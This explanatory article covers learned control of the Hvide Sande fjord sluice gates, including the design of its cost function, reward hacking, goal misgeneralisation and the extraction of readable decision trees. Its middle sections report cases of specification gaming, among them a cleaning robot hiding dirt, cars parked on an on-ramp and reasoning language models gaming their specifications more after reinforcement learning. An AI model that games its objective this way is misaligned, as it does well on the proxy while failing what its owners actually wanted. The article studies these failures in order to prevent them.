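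The range term measures how long the fjord is out of range but not how far. During normal tides, the hand-written baseline rules kept the fjord in range only 63.2% of the time, but it never fell more than 1 mm below the lower limit. During high water, they kept it in range 76.9% of the time, but it peaked 2 cm above the upper limit. The cost function therefore ranks the 1 mm breach as worse. In a flood too large to drain within three days, the term would be the same whether the fjord was 1 cm or 50 cm over the limit, so it would not reward the controller for limiting the damage. Penalizing the size of a breach as well as its duration would fix this.

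With the weights in the formula, the learned controllers stayed in range throughout all three scenarios. They did about as well as the baseline for fish and boats but moved the gates more often, making 40 changes during normal tides compared with the baseline's 26.

### The weight experiment

Kristjansen and colleagues then varied the weight on S.1 and kept the other three fixed. They tried six values from 10 to $10^6$, each ten times the last, and trained 50 controllers for each weight in each scenario, 900 in all.

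The worst of the 900 was outside the range for about 0.55% of the time, or some 24 minutes in three days, and missed it by millimetres. The researchers think this might be acceptable in practice. Almost all violations occurred at weights below $10^3$, so they suggest $10^3$ for future work.

Higher weights came with longer waits for boats and, mainly in the normal and high-water scenarios, more blocked fish passage. If the longest wait exceeds ten minutes, the controller left the gates open at a point when it could have shut them for a boat. In the worst cases a boat waited more than 40 minutes, which the researchers say is likely unacceptable. During normal tides, the number of gate changes fell as the weight rose, but there was no clear pattern in the other two scenarios.

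Boats probably wait longer when the fjord's level has a larger weight because of how the controller learns. The best policy that never leaves the safe range is the same at $10^4$ as at $10^6$, because the first term is zero whatever its weight. But at $10^6$, a 40-minute wait adds as much to the cost function as a hundredth of a second outside the range, and Kristjansen and colleagues had warned that a learner may need more time to tell apart options that differ by so little. Choosing a very large weight out of caution can therefore make the controller worse at everything else when training runs are limited.

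The experiment does not determine the other three weights, which the researchers leave to future work. They add that the best values depend on the balance the system's owner wants, which makes the choice "a political matter". None of the six requirements specifies, for example, how many minutes a fishing boat should wait to avoid one gate movement.

### Reward hacking and the on-ramp

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when a policy does well on the proxy but badly on what the owner wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the scoring is wrong, which engineers fix by changing the reward, from cases in which the simulator lacks a constraint that everyone took for granted. The survey describes the boundary as fuzzy. At Hvide Sande, for example, engineers could add salinity as either a cost term or a guard.

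In the standard experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and sorted the proxies into three kinds (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022).

- *Misweighting* means that the proxy contains the right aims in the wrong proportions. A weight of 10 on S.1 would be an example for most owners.
- A *wrong ontology* means that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, as with open-gate time for fish. Pan and colleagues also put proxies that leave out an aim in this group, so the missing salinity belongs here.
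- A *wrong scope* means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. The fjord's cost function treats the water surface as flat and stops counting after three days.

Their best-known case is a motorway on-ramp. Simulated human drivers fill the motorway, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars merging from the ramp. The owner wants short journeys for everybody, and the proxy for this is the average speed of all vehicles, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

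Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Suppose there are 20 cars and merging slows them all to 22 m/s. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 25 m/s, the average is 23.75 m/s. The proxy, average speed, improves even though the passengers in the parked car never arrive. The policy controlled cars rather than a ramp signal, but it had the same effect as a closed gate.

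Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those five, results dropped suddenly when the network passed a certain size and its behaviour changed qualitatively.

| Kind of fault | Proxies tested | Worse true result | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary proxies fail. The sudden shifts matter more for an operator, because tests on a smaller controller would have given no warning of them. The precision of control mattered as well as network size. When the researchers let the traffic policy set its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true result got worse. Kristjansen and colleagues want to try finer gate settings next, which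 would be a good time to recheck their proxies.

The pattern also appears in models newer than the small networks of 2022. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Language models are very different from gate controllers, so this is only weak evidence about sluice control.

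Checking that a proxy rises and falls with the true objective isn't enough to catch a bad one. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, including ones with reward hacking. The correlation also depends on the policy controlling the cars. With average speed as the proxy, they measured a negative correlation under their learned policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured a clear positive one in the same on-ramp task when the cars followed a model of human driving. Similarly, records from the guards at Hvide Sande could show a correlation between open gates and fish that might not hold under a controller that opens the gates at different times.

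### Penalties that make a blackout attractive

A cost function can also fail because of the scale of its penalties. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) trained controllers to run a simulated grid with five substations by disconnecting and reconnecting power lines or moving them between connection points inside a substation. The researchers warn that if the rewards are mostly negative, a controller may learn to crash the grid early, because a collapse ends the run and prevents further penalties.

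The condition for this is simple. Suppose normal operation costs $c$ per step, a collapse costs $P$ once, and $T$ steps remain. Collapsing now is cheaper if

$$P < c\,T$$

Training runs in this study last up to 864 steps of five minutes. With $c = 1$ and $P = 300$, a blackout at the start costs 300, while three days of service cost 864, so the blackout has the lower total cost. Most reinforcement learning also *discounts* the future, multiplying costs by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 for each step of delay. The right-hand side then becomes $c\,(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and the blackout now has the higher cost. The same penalties can therefore be safe or disastrous depending on $\gamma$, which engineers often choose for other reasons.

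This is a warning about design, and Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues don't report a controller that did it. They avoided the problem with a reward that is zero for illegal actions and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Their formula includes the price of electricity, but the price cancels out, leaving the power delivered divided by the power generated. Every further step of operation adds to the score, so ending the run early only loses reward. They also use the equivalent of a guard, removing illegal actions, such as reconnecting a line under maintenance, from the list.

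Others in the field penalise illegal actions instead. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) list the reward functions of published grid controllers in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. The score for a collapse ranges from 0 to −300 across these functions, and one design sums four terms with weights 30, 200, 20 and 3. They write that designing such a reward by hand can be extremely complicated.

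*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching example, shows how a reward can make failure the best policy. A program moves around a small grid with pits that end the run. If the reward for falling into a pit exceeds 7.774, the best policy is to walk into the nearest one. With the reward set to 20, Q-learning found that policy in all ten attempts. This mistake is cruder than the one in the grid warning because the program receives a reward directly for failing.

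Every term in the fjord's cost function is a penalty, which is the design Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn about. This particular failure cannot occur here, however, because every run lasts three days whatever happens to the water.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true objective and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

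$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is *hackable* if some switch from one policy to another improves the proxy score but worsens performance on the true objective. If no such switch exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable, depending on their size. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, which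 are really worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing that stays in. By that rule, a cost function could leave out salinity in the fjord if salinity mattered less than one gate change, which would be hard to argue.

The main theorem is much stricter. It applies when the set of policies includes every *stochastic* policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores all policies equally.

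The reason lies in the geometry. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it. Each reward function is therefore an arrow $r$ in a space with one axis per pair. Consider two arrows $r_1$ and $r_2$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, counting only the directions in which policies can differ. Moving the visit frequencies a little way along

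$$d = \frac{r_1}{|r_1|} - \frac{r_2}{|r_2|}$$

changes the first total in proportion to $|r_1|(1-\cos\theta)$, which is positive, and the second in proportion to $-|r_2|(1-\cos\theta)$, which is negative. Random policies can make such small shifts, so the two rewards disagree somewhere unless the arrows point the same way. By this standard, even a cost function with all the right terms is hackable if one weight is slightly off.

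The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It makes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to the next, so a proxy counts as hackable even if no realistic training run would make the bad switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the definition conservative. However, for any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair exists. The fjord controller falls under this exception once learning has divided the readings into cells, because three deterministic choices per cell give a finite number of policies. This result doesn't guarantee that the engineers' proxy is unhackable.

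### Staying close to current practice

Laidlaw and colleagues call that standard too restrictive and measure a proxy against a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. To counter this, they subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy spends more time in situations the base policy rarely reaches. This improved the true reward in every environment they tested, including the on-ramp.

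Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that still has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy. Scale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Let $g$ be the new policy's average proxy score and $D$ its distance from the base policy, the average squared relative difference in how often the two visit each state and action. The true improvement is then at least

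$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - g^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $D = 2$, this gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, a guaranteed gain. If the new policy scores the same but has $D = 5$, the result is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the bound no longer guarantees a gain. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the base policy also reaches. In simulation, the method gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

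At Hvide Sande, the guards' practice would be the natural base policy. Engineers would still have to know $r$, and for the fish proxy that means counting fish for a while. Staying close to current practice also limits how much a controller can improve on it. That matters here because the baseline rules, which follow the guards' guidelines, failed to keep the system within the safe range in all three scenarios.

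Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this on similar tasks, including dosing insulin for a simulated patient. In that task, the true objective is the patient's health and the faulty proxy is the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues had used them the other way round, with treatment cost as the true objective for a poorer patient and health risk as the proxy. Which objective is right depends on whose interests the controller serves, so no algorithm can determine it.

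*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) also addresses the choice between penalties and hard limits. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor can't distinguish the two. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 out of about 24 and delivered no dirt. Trained with demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for tricks (hiding or abandoning dirt), it scored 23 again and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei also proves that in this world the gain in the sensor's score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of tricks. A hard limit of $K$ tricks would therefore guarantee that the dirt delivered is at least the gain minus $K$, while a penalty only discourages tricks. Osei tested the penalty and left the hard limit for future work.

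The proof works because each piece of dirt the robot deals with can only end up delivered, hidden or abandoned, and Osei knew all three outcomes in advance. Engineers at a sluice have no complete list of possible outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same objection to constraints in general, which they say move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

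## What the controller learns beyond its cost function

Even if the cost function includes every aim and weights each one as the owner wants, training applies it only to states that occur in the simulator. In all other states, the action depends on which features of the readings the policy came to rely on. The *learned criterion* is the feature, or combination of features, that a trained policy responds to. If it differs from the intended rule but leads to the same actions throughout training, both have the same cost, and more training won't separate them.

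### Many policies with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in models that make predictions. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. If $R(f)$ is the average error of a model $f$ on such data, these models form the set

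$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $R_{min}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. Members of this set can behave very differently elsewhere. Which one comes out of training can depend on the *seed*, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices.

The simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.20 per day both when $\beta = 0.30$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.45$ and $D = 4$, so both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 12%. Fitting the early data more carefully cannot determine which forecast is right.

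The researchers then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the top scorer would not have solved the problem.

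A hospital example is closer to gate control because the questionable feature was the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test, which most patients routinely have in the morning. Patients who need closer watching also have it at other hours, so the time of a test helps predict risk, for reasons that have more to do with hospital routine than with kidneys. All 15 models had similar scores, but their performance fell by different amounts when the researchers shifted the recorded times. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions at mostly different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the timestamp scored just as well on the ordinary data.

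### Policies that pursue a correlate of the goal

Comparing several seeds reveals a problem only if the seeds disagree. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found policies that went wrong in the same way across several seeds. In one experiment, a policy played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character still cleared the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

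The reward was correct throughout, and the policy's score fell as soon as the coin moved, so this isn't reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation*: the policy remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different objective. A policy that got stuck at the first obstacle would be a *capability* failure instead. Goal misgeneralisation can be worse for gates, because a controller that freezes leaves them where they are, while one that acts on the wrong objective can move all 14 at the worst moment.

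"Run right" is an incomplete summary of what this policy learned. The policy missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have, so the coin had some influence. The researchers also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the policy was heading for it. The character reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the training method also produces a second network, which estimates how good each state is, and this network gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall. Anyone who relied on those estimates to understand the policy would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall. Plain Q-learning avoids this particular mismatch because its policy comes directly from its estimates.

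In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term without requiring the policy to represent a goal. The policy must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other task. In one of their experiments, a policy collects apples in a small grid world, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The researchers trained it on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. A policy trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200, because its training included periods without monsters. The length of the runs used in training can therefore influence the learned criterion even when the reward stays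 the same.

More varied training also helped in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the policy went for the coin far more often. A maze task required much more variation. They varied the target's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the policy kept heading for the corner until they made that region quite large.

### Control results from 2025 and 2026

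*Domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training, is the usual way to add such variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it can still produce goal misgeneralisation. This can happen because ordinary training reduces the average cost. Suppose a faulty policy has a cost 1,000 higher than the best policy's on 1% of simulated days and the same cost on all others. Its average cost is only 10 higher, and training may stop before it removes so small a difference. The study instead minimises a policy's largest *regret*, where regret is the gap between the policy's result and the best possible result in the same conditions. The faulty policy's largest regret is 1,000, so training is less likely to stop before correcting it.

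In theory, this objective prevents goal misgeneralisation even when training only comes close to the optimum. In the study's grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than domain randomisation but did not always find the policy they were designed to find. This is consistent with the 2% result from CoinRun, because how much a rare case affects training depends on how often it occurs, how large a loss it causes and how long training continues.

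Variation between seeds remains common in control. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that behave in qualitatively different ways after training under identical conditions, and proposes training for consistent behaviour as well as a high score. A controller like the one at Hvide Sande, which relearns up to four times a day, might therefore follow different policies after two identical forecasts.

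*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several kinds of policy to control a low-cost robot arm by imitating recorded demonstrations. For a pretrained model called SmolVLA, the seed affected only the order of the data and the random noise, yet it influenced whether the arm started moving at all. The recordings begin with an idle stretch, and how strongly the model learned to stay idle appears to have varied with the seed. For another policy, called ACT, the differences among the four seeds were no larger than chance would produce at any given number of demonstrations, so seed sensitivity depends on the method. The guards' records would give a gate controller similar training data, because in most ten-minute periods nobody moves a gate.

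Even controllers that behave identically may use different criteria. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions while relying on different features. Watching them under familiar conditions would not reveal the difference. The researchers also found that groups of such policies coped better with changed conditions than single policies did.

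### A gate that follows the clock

A hypothetical controller receives the time of day and the sea level, although the real fjord policy doesn't receive the time. It must drain the fjord, whose level stays at 0.10 m throughout the example. The intended rule is to open all 14 gates whenever the sea is lower than the fjord and shut them otherwise, and the cost function penalizes every departure from this rule.

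The engineers make one simplification: their simulated tide takes exactly twelve hours. With $t$ in hours after midnight, the sea level is

$$h_s(t) = 0.10 + 0.30 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

High water comes at midnight and noon, and the sea is below the fjord from 03:00 to 09:00 and from 15:00 to 21:00. A policy that opens the gates during those hours, using only the clock, makes no mistakes in training. If the sea gauge is accurate, this rule has the same cost as one that opens the gates when the gauge reads below the fjord level, and which rule the controller learns depends on chance or the design of the learning method. If waves disturb the gauge, the clock rule does better because the clock has no noise.

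On a plot of sea level against time, the intended decision boundary is a horizontal line at 0.10 m, while the learned boundary is four vertical lines at 03:00, 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00. All the training states lie on a single wave that crosses the horizontal line at the same four times. The two rules disagree when the sea is above 0.10 m during opening hours or below it during closing hours, and no training states fall in those areas.

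A real tidal cycle takes about 12 hours and 25 minutes, so the tide falls behind the clock by roughly 50 minutes a day. If both start together, the disagreement grows quickly:

| Days since the start | Tide behind the clock | Share of time the two rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50 min | 14% |
| 3 | 2 h 30 min | 42% |
| 7 | 5 h 50 min | 97% |
| 15 | One full cycle and 5 min | 1% |

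At 04:00 on day 3, an hour and a half after high water, the sea is at 0.32 m. The clock rule opens all 14 gates, and about 690 m³/s flows into the fjord that the controller is supposed to drain, according to the twin's flow equation. A guard like the one for S.2 would prevent this in calm weather but not in a wind of 10 m/s. After a week, the gates do almost exactly the opposite of what the engineers intended. By day 15 the rules agree again, so an acceptance test on that day would find almost nothing wrong.

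Training on real tides from a whole fortnight would break the link between clock and tide. Removing the clock from the inputs would also work here, but another reading can take its place. For example, with the gates shut in January, the twin's fjord rises by a steady 2.6 cm a day, so its level works as a rough clock during a long storm. It is unknown whether the real fjord policy uses the level this way.

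### Three causes of the same bad act

Suppose a learned controller keeps 14 gates open until the fjord falls to −0.05 m. Several faults could cause this, and each needs a different repair. The cost function may be wrong because the engineers entered the lower limit as −0.10 m. Training may have stopped before the controller learned to shut the gates in time. Or the simulated streams may carry too much water, so that the fjord refills in simulation but not in reality.

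Operators can tell the causes apart by comparing the learned policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\pi'$ that avoids the bad action. They calculate the cost of both policies under the written cost function, first in the simulator and then with data from the real installation.

| Cause | Written cost in the simulator | Written cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | $\pi$ costs more than $\pi'$ | Not needed for the diagnosis |
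| Wrong simulator | $\pi$ costs the same or less | $\pi$ costs more |
| Wrong cost | $\pi$ costs the same or less | $\pi$ costs the same or less |

The second row shows underspecification, where the two policies tie in the simulator. The simulator's equations may be accurate, but it covers too narrow a range of situations to distinguish the two policies, as happened with the clock. A real case can have more than one cause. Operators can rarely try both policies on the real gates, so they usually have to fill in the last column from records or a better model.

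*Q-Learning Lab*, the teaching study with the pits, contains a clear example of two of these causes. A program starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps away and worth 10 points, the nearest pit is four steps away, and each step that doesn't end the run subtracts 0.1 points. The program discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. The study changed the reward for falling into a pit and compared Q-learning's behavior with that of the best possible policy, which is easy to calculate for such a small grid.

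| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy | Learned policy, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, every time |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, every time |

At +20 the reward is wrong, and Q-learning correctly finds the policy that the reward makes best. At +5 the goal is still worth more, but the pit is closer and ends the run. Every training run ended in a pit, so the program had almost no chance to learn what the goal was worth. More exploration, meaning more trials of actions that don't look best yet, would fix the problem at +5 but change nothing at +20. Ekkachai Jueng, who wrote the study, reports first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

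Nobody can calculate the best policy for the fjord exactly. Finding a policy with a lower simulated cost proves that training fell short, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that training was sufficient. Insufficient training probably explains the long boat waits in the weight experiment. Training is also likely to remain insufficient in rare states. In *Q-Learning Lab*, with the pits back at their normal penalty and 50,000 training runs, the learned action was one of the best available in 98.5% of states. The remaining errors were in states far from the start that the program seldom visited.

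Errors in the simulator are harder to find because every simulated test contains them too. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, argues that reinforcement learning can amplify such errors, because if a numerical flaw makes an action look rewarding, training will find and reinforce it. For example, if a flow simulation damps eddies too strongly, an actuator meant to suppress them will look more effective than it is, because the excess damping also suppresses them. Jagtap reviews high-speed air flow, which is especially difficult to simulate, so the article doesn't indicate how often this happens with water gates.

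*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm trained to insert a peg into a hole. In some training runs, the policy learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This trick worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real arm because it depended on precise timing. The researchers trained several policies, added random errors to their actions in simulation, and kept the one with the highest success rate. They report that this test correlated well with performance on the real arm. Kristjansen and colleagues also kept the best of three controllers, but a ranking without added errors can't distinguish a robust policy from one that depends on exact timing.

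### How well the fjord controller did

Kristjansen and colleagues compared the learned controllers with the hand-written baseline rules over three-day stretches of 2018 with normal, low and high seas. They simulated each controller 100 times per stretch, with boats arriving at random.

| Sea | Controller | Time in range | Lowest and highest fjord level | Time open for fish, when possible | Gate changes |
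|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Baseline | 63.2% | −0.1 cm, 7.3 cm | 95.7% | 26 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | 4.0 cm, 7.6 cm | 99.1% | 40 |
| Low | Baseline | 82.0% | −0.2 cm, 14.7 cm | 99.6% | 36 |
| Low | Learned | 100% | 3.5 cm, 14.7 cm | 99.5% | 37 |
| High | Baseline | 76.9% | 5.5 cm, 27.0 cm | 95.6% | 26 |
| High | Learned | 100% | 6.0 cm, 17.2 cm | 96.4% | 32 |

The longest boat wait averaged about nine minutes for every controller.

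The gap in the normal stretch looks much larger than it is, because the baseline's breaches were only about 1 mm deep. Its rules drain the fjord down to 0.00 m, and a single ten-minute decision can lower the level by more than a millimetre. The gates then shut, and in November the streams need over an hour to raise the level by 1 mm. A baseline that stopped draining at 0.01 m would probably have avoided nearly all of these breaches, and the one in the low-water stretch too. The researchers report no test of such a baseline, which would be a fairer comparison because the learned controllers kept a margin of several centimetres.

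The result for high water is more impressive, with a peak almost 10 cm below the baseline's. But the learned controller had trained on a simulation of the coming three days, while the baseline saw only current readings, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of knowing the future. To separate them, the researchers would have to give the same forecast to hand-written rules or to *model predictive control*, which uses a given model to plan ahead and recalculates the plan at every step. They expect their method to outperform model predictive control because it has more time to calculate, but they didn't test this.

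The test was also easier than the training. The researchers used the same three days for both, and for the test they left out the small random errors they had added to the training data. Reusing the same days is partly defensible, since the design calls for a new policy with every forecast and each policy only has to suit the days ahead. But in service, those days will differ from the forecast. If the fjord is 30 cm above the forecast sea level and the sea is 10 cm higher than forecast, the outflow through the same gates falls by 18%. A realistic test would train the policy on an archived forecast and evaluate it on the measurements that followed.

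The weight experiment used 900 controllers, so the good range-keeping is unlikely to be a lucky result of one seed. The experiment is weaker evidence about the learned criterion, because it compared the controllers' results and not their actions in the same states. Controllers with equally good results could still open the gates at different times in a storm unlike the three test stretches.

The "100%" is also based on a single water level for the whole fjord. If the average is 0.12 m and a strong wind tilts the surface evenly by the 70 cm mentioned earlier, the level is 0.47 m at one end and −0.23 m at the other. The simulated level would still be in range while one shore flooded and the other dried out. The tilt also affects the controller's decisions, because its fjord gauge is beside the lock. When the wind pushes water away from that end, the gauge reads below the fjord's average, and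 the controller may let in sea water even though the fjord as a whole is already full.

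## Rewriting a learned controller as readable rules

An operator who wants to know which criterion a controller has learned can try to express its policy as readable rules. Some controllers are *readable by construction* because the rules are the policy, so someone who reads "open above 0.05 m" knows what the gate will do. If the controller is opaque, engineers can fit a *surrogate policy*, a simpler policy that imitates the original. The rules then describe the surrogate, and how well they predict the original depends on the surrogate's *fidelity*, the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. If engineers install the surrogate in place of the original, fidelity no longer matters, but they have to test the surrogate like any other controller.

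A readable rule can still be a bad one. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) require not only transparency but also that an expert be able to justify each effect to the people involved. The rule that opened the gates by the clock would be transparent but would fail this second condition.

### A policy as a decision tree

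UPPAAL STRATEGO outputs the fjord policy as a decision tree, so that controller is readable by construction, at least in principle. Each branch of tests ends in a *leaf*, which names an action. Kristjansen and colleagues don't print a learned tree, but their hand-written baseline rules fit the same format:

```
Is a boat coming in?
  yes: 0 gates
  no:  Do the levels differ by 1 m or more?
         yes: 0 gates
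         no:  Is the fjord higher than the sea?
                yes: Is the fjord above 0.00 m?
                       yes: 14 gates
                       no:  0 gates
                no:  Is the fjord below 0.25 m?
                       no:  0 gates
                       yes: Is the wind at least 8 m/s?
                              yes: 14 gates
                              no:  1 gate
```

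This tree has six tests and seven leaves, 13 nodes in all. With the fjord at 0.20 m, the sea at 0.30 m, a wind of 5 m/s and no boat, a reader answers five tests and reaches the decision, which is one open gate. Those five answers fully explain the decision.

The size of a tree depends heavily on the tests it may use. Many tree-fitting programs only allow tests that compare one reading with a constant, such as "is the sea below 0.10 m?". A tree built from these tests can't directly compare the fjord level with the sea level, so it has to approximate the comparison in steps. Covering the fjord's safe range in 1 cm steps takes 24 tests to find the right step, 25 to compare the sea level, and 50 leaves. That is 99 nodes, whereas a direct comparison would need one test and two leaves. The fjord model avoids this problem because the program passes the direction of flow to the learner as a separate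 input.

Other controllers from UPPAAL STRATEGO have been far too large to read. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes one that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The software produced it as a table of 300,000 lines, which standard methods turned into a decision tree of 987 nodes.

### Extracting a tree with VIPER

A neural network contains no tree to print, so engineers have to fit one. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Written for costs, it works as follows:

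1. Run the trained policy $\sigma$ in the simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that $\sigma$ chooses there.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the damage that the worst possible action would do:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\sigma(s))$$

4. Draw a training set from the recorded states, picking each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and fit a tree to it.
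5. Run the new tree in the simulator, ask $\sigma$ what it would have done in the states the tree reached, and add those states to the collection. Then repeat from step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in testing.

Step 5 matters because a tree's mistakes lead to states the original controller never reaches. In the high-water test, the learned fjord controller kept the level below 0.18 m. A tree that copied it with small errors might let the level rise to 0.23 m, and its training data would have no examples of how to bring the level back down.

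The weights let a small tree use its few tests where they matter. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER, an older method that repeats the same loop without weights, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance.

The weights also reflect the priorities of the cost function. If a bad choice in one state leads to a minute outside the safe range, and a bad choice in another leads to an extra gate change, VIPER would draw the first state 50,000 times as often at Hvide Sande. A tree fitted this way could describe very well how the controller manages water levels but be nearly useless for understanding how it handles boats.

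Some policies don't fit into a tree of any reasonable size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the trees extracted from them perform poorly. VIPER also needs to query the policy in every round, so an auditor who gets only log files from a supplier can't use it. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method for that situation. It fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the readings, to recorded decisions, and gives more weight to those where the choice of action affected the result most.

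An extracted tree can have faults that the original network doesn't. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a simplified version of Pong and extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. A proof tool then found a starting position from which the tree lost, because the paddle swung back and forth near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that position correctly. An inspector who treated the tree as a description of the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have. An inspector can also miss a fault in the network because the tree doesn't share it.

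### Making trees smaller

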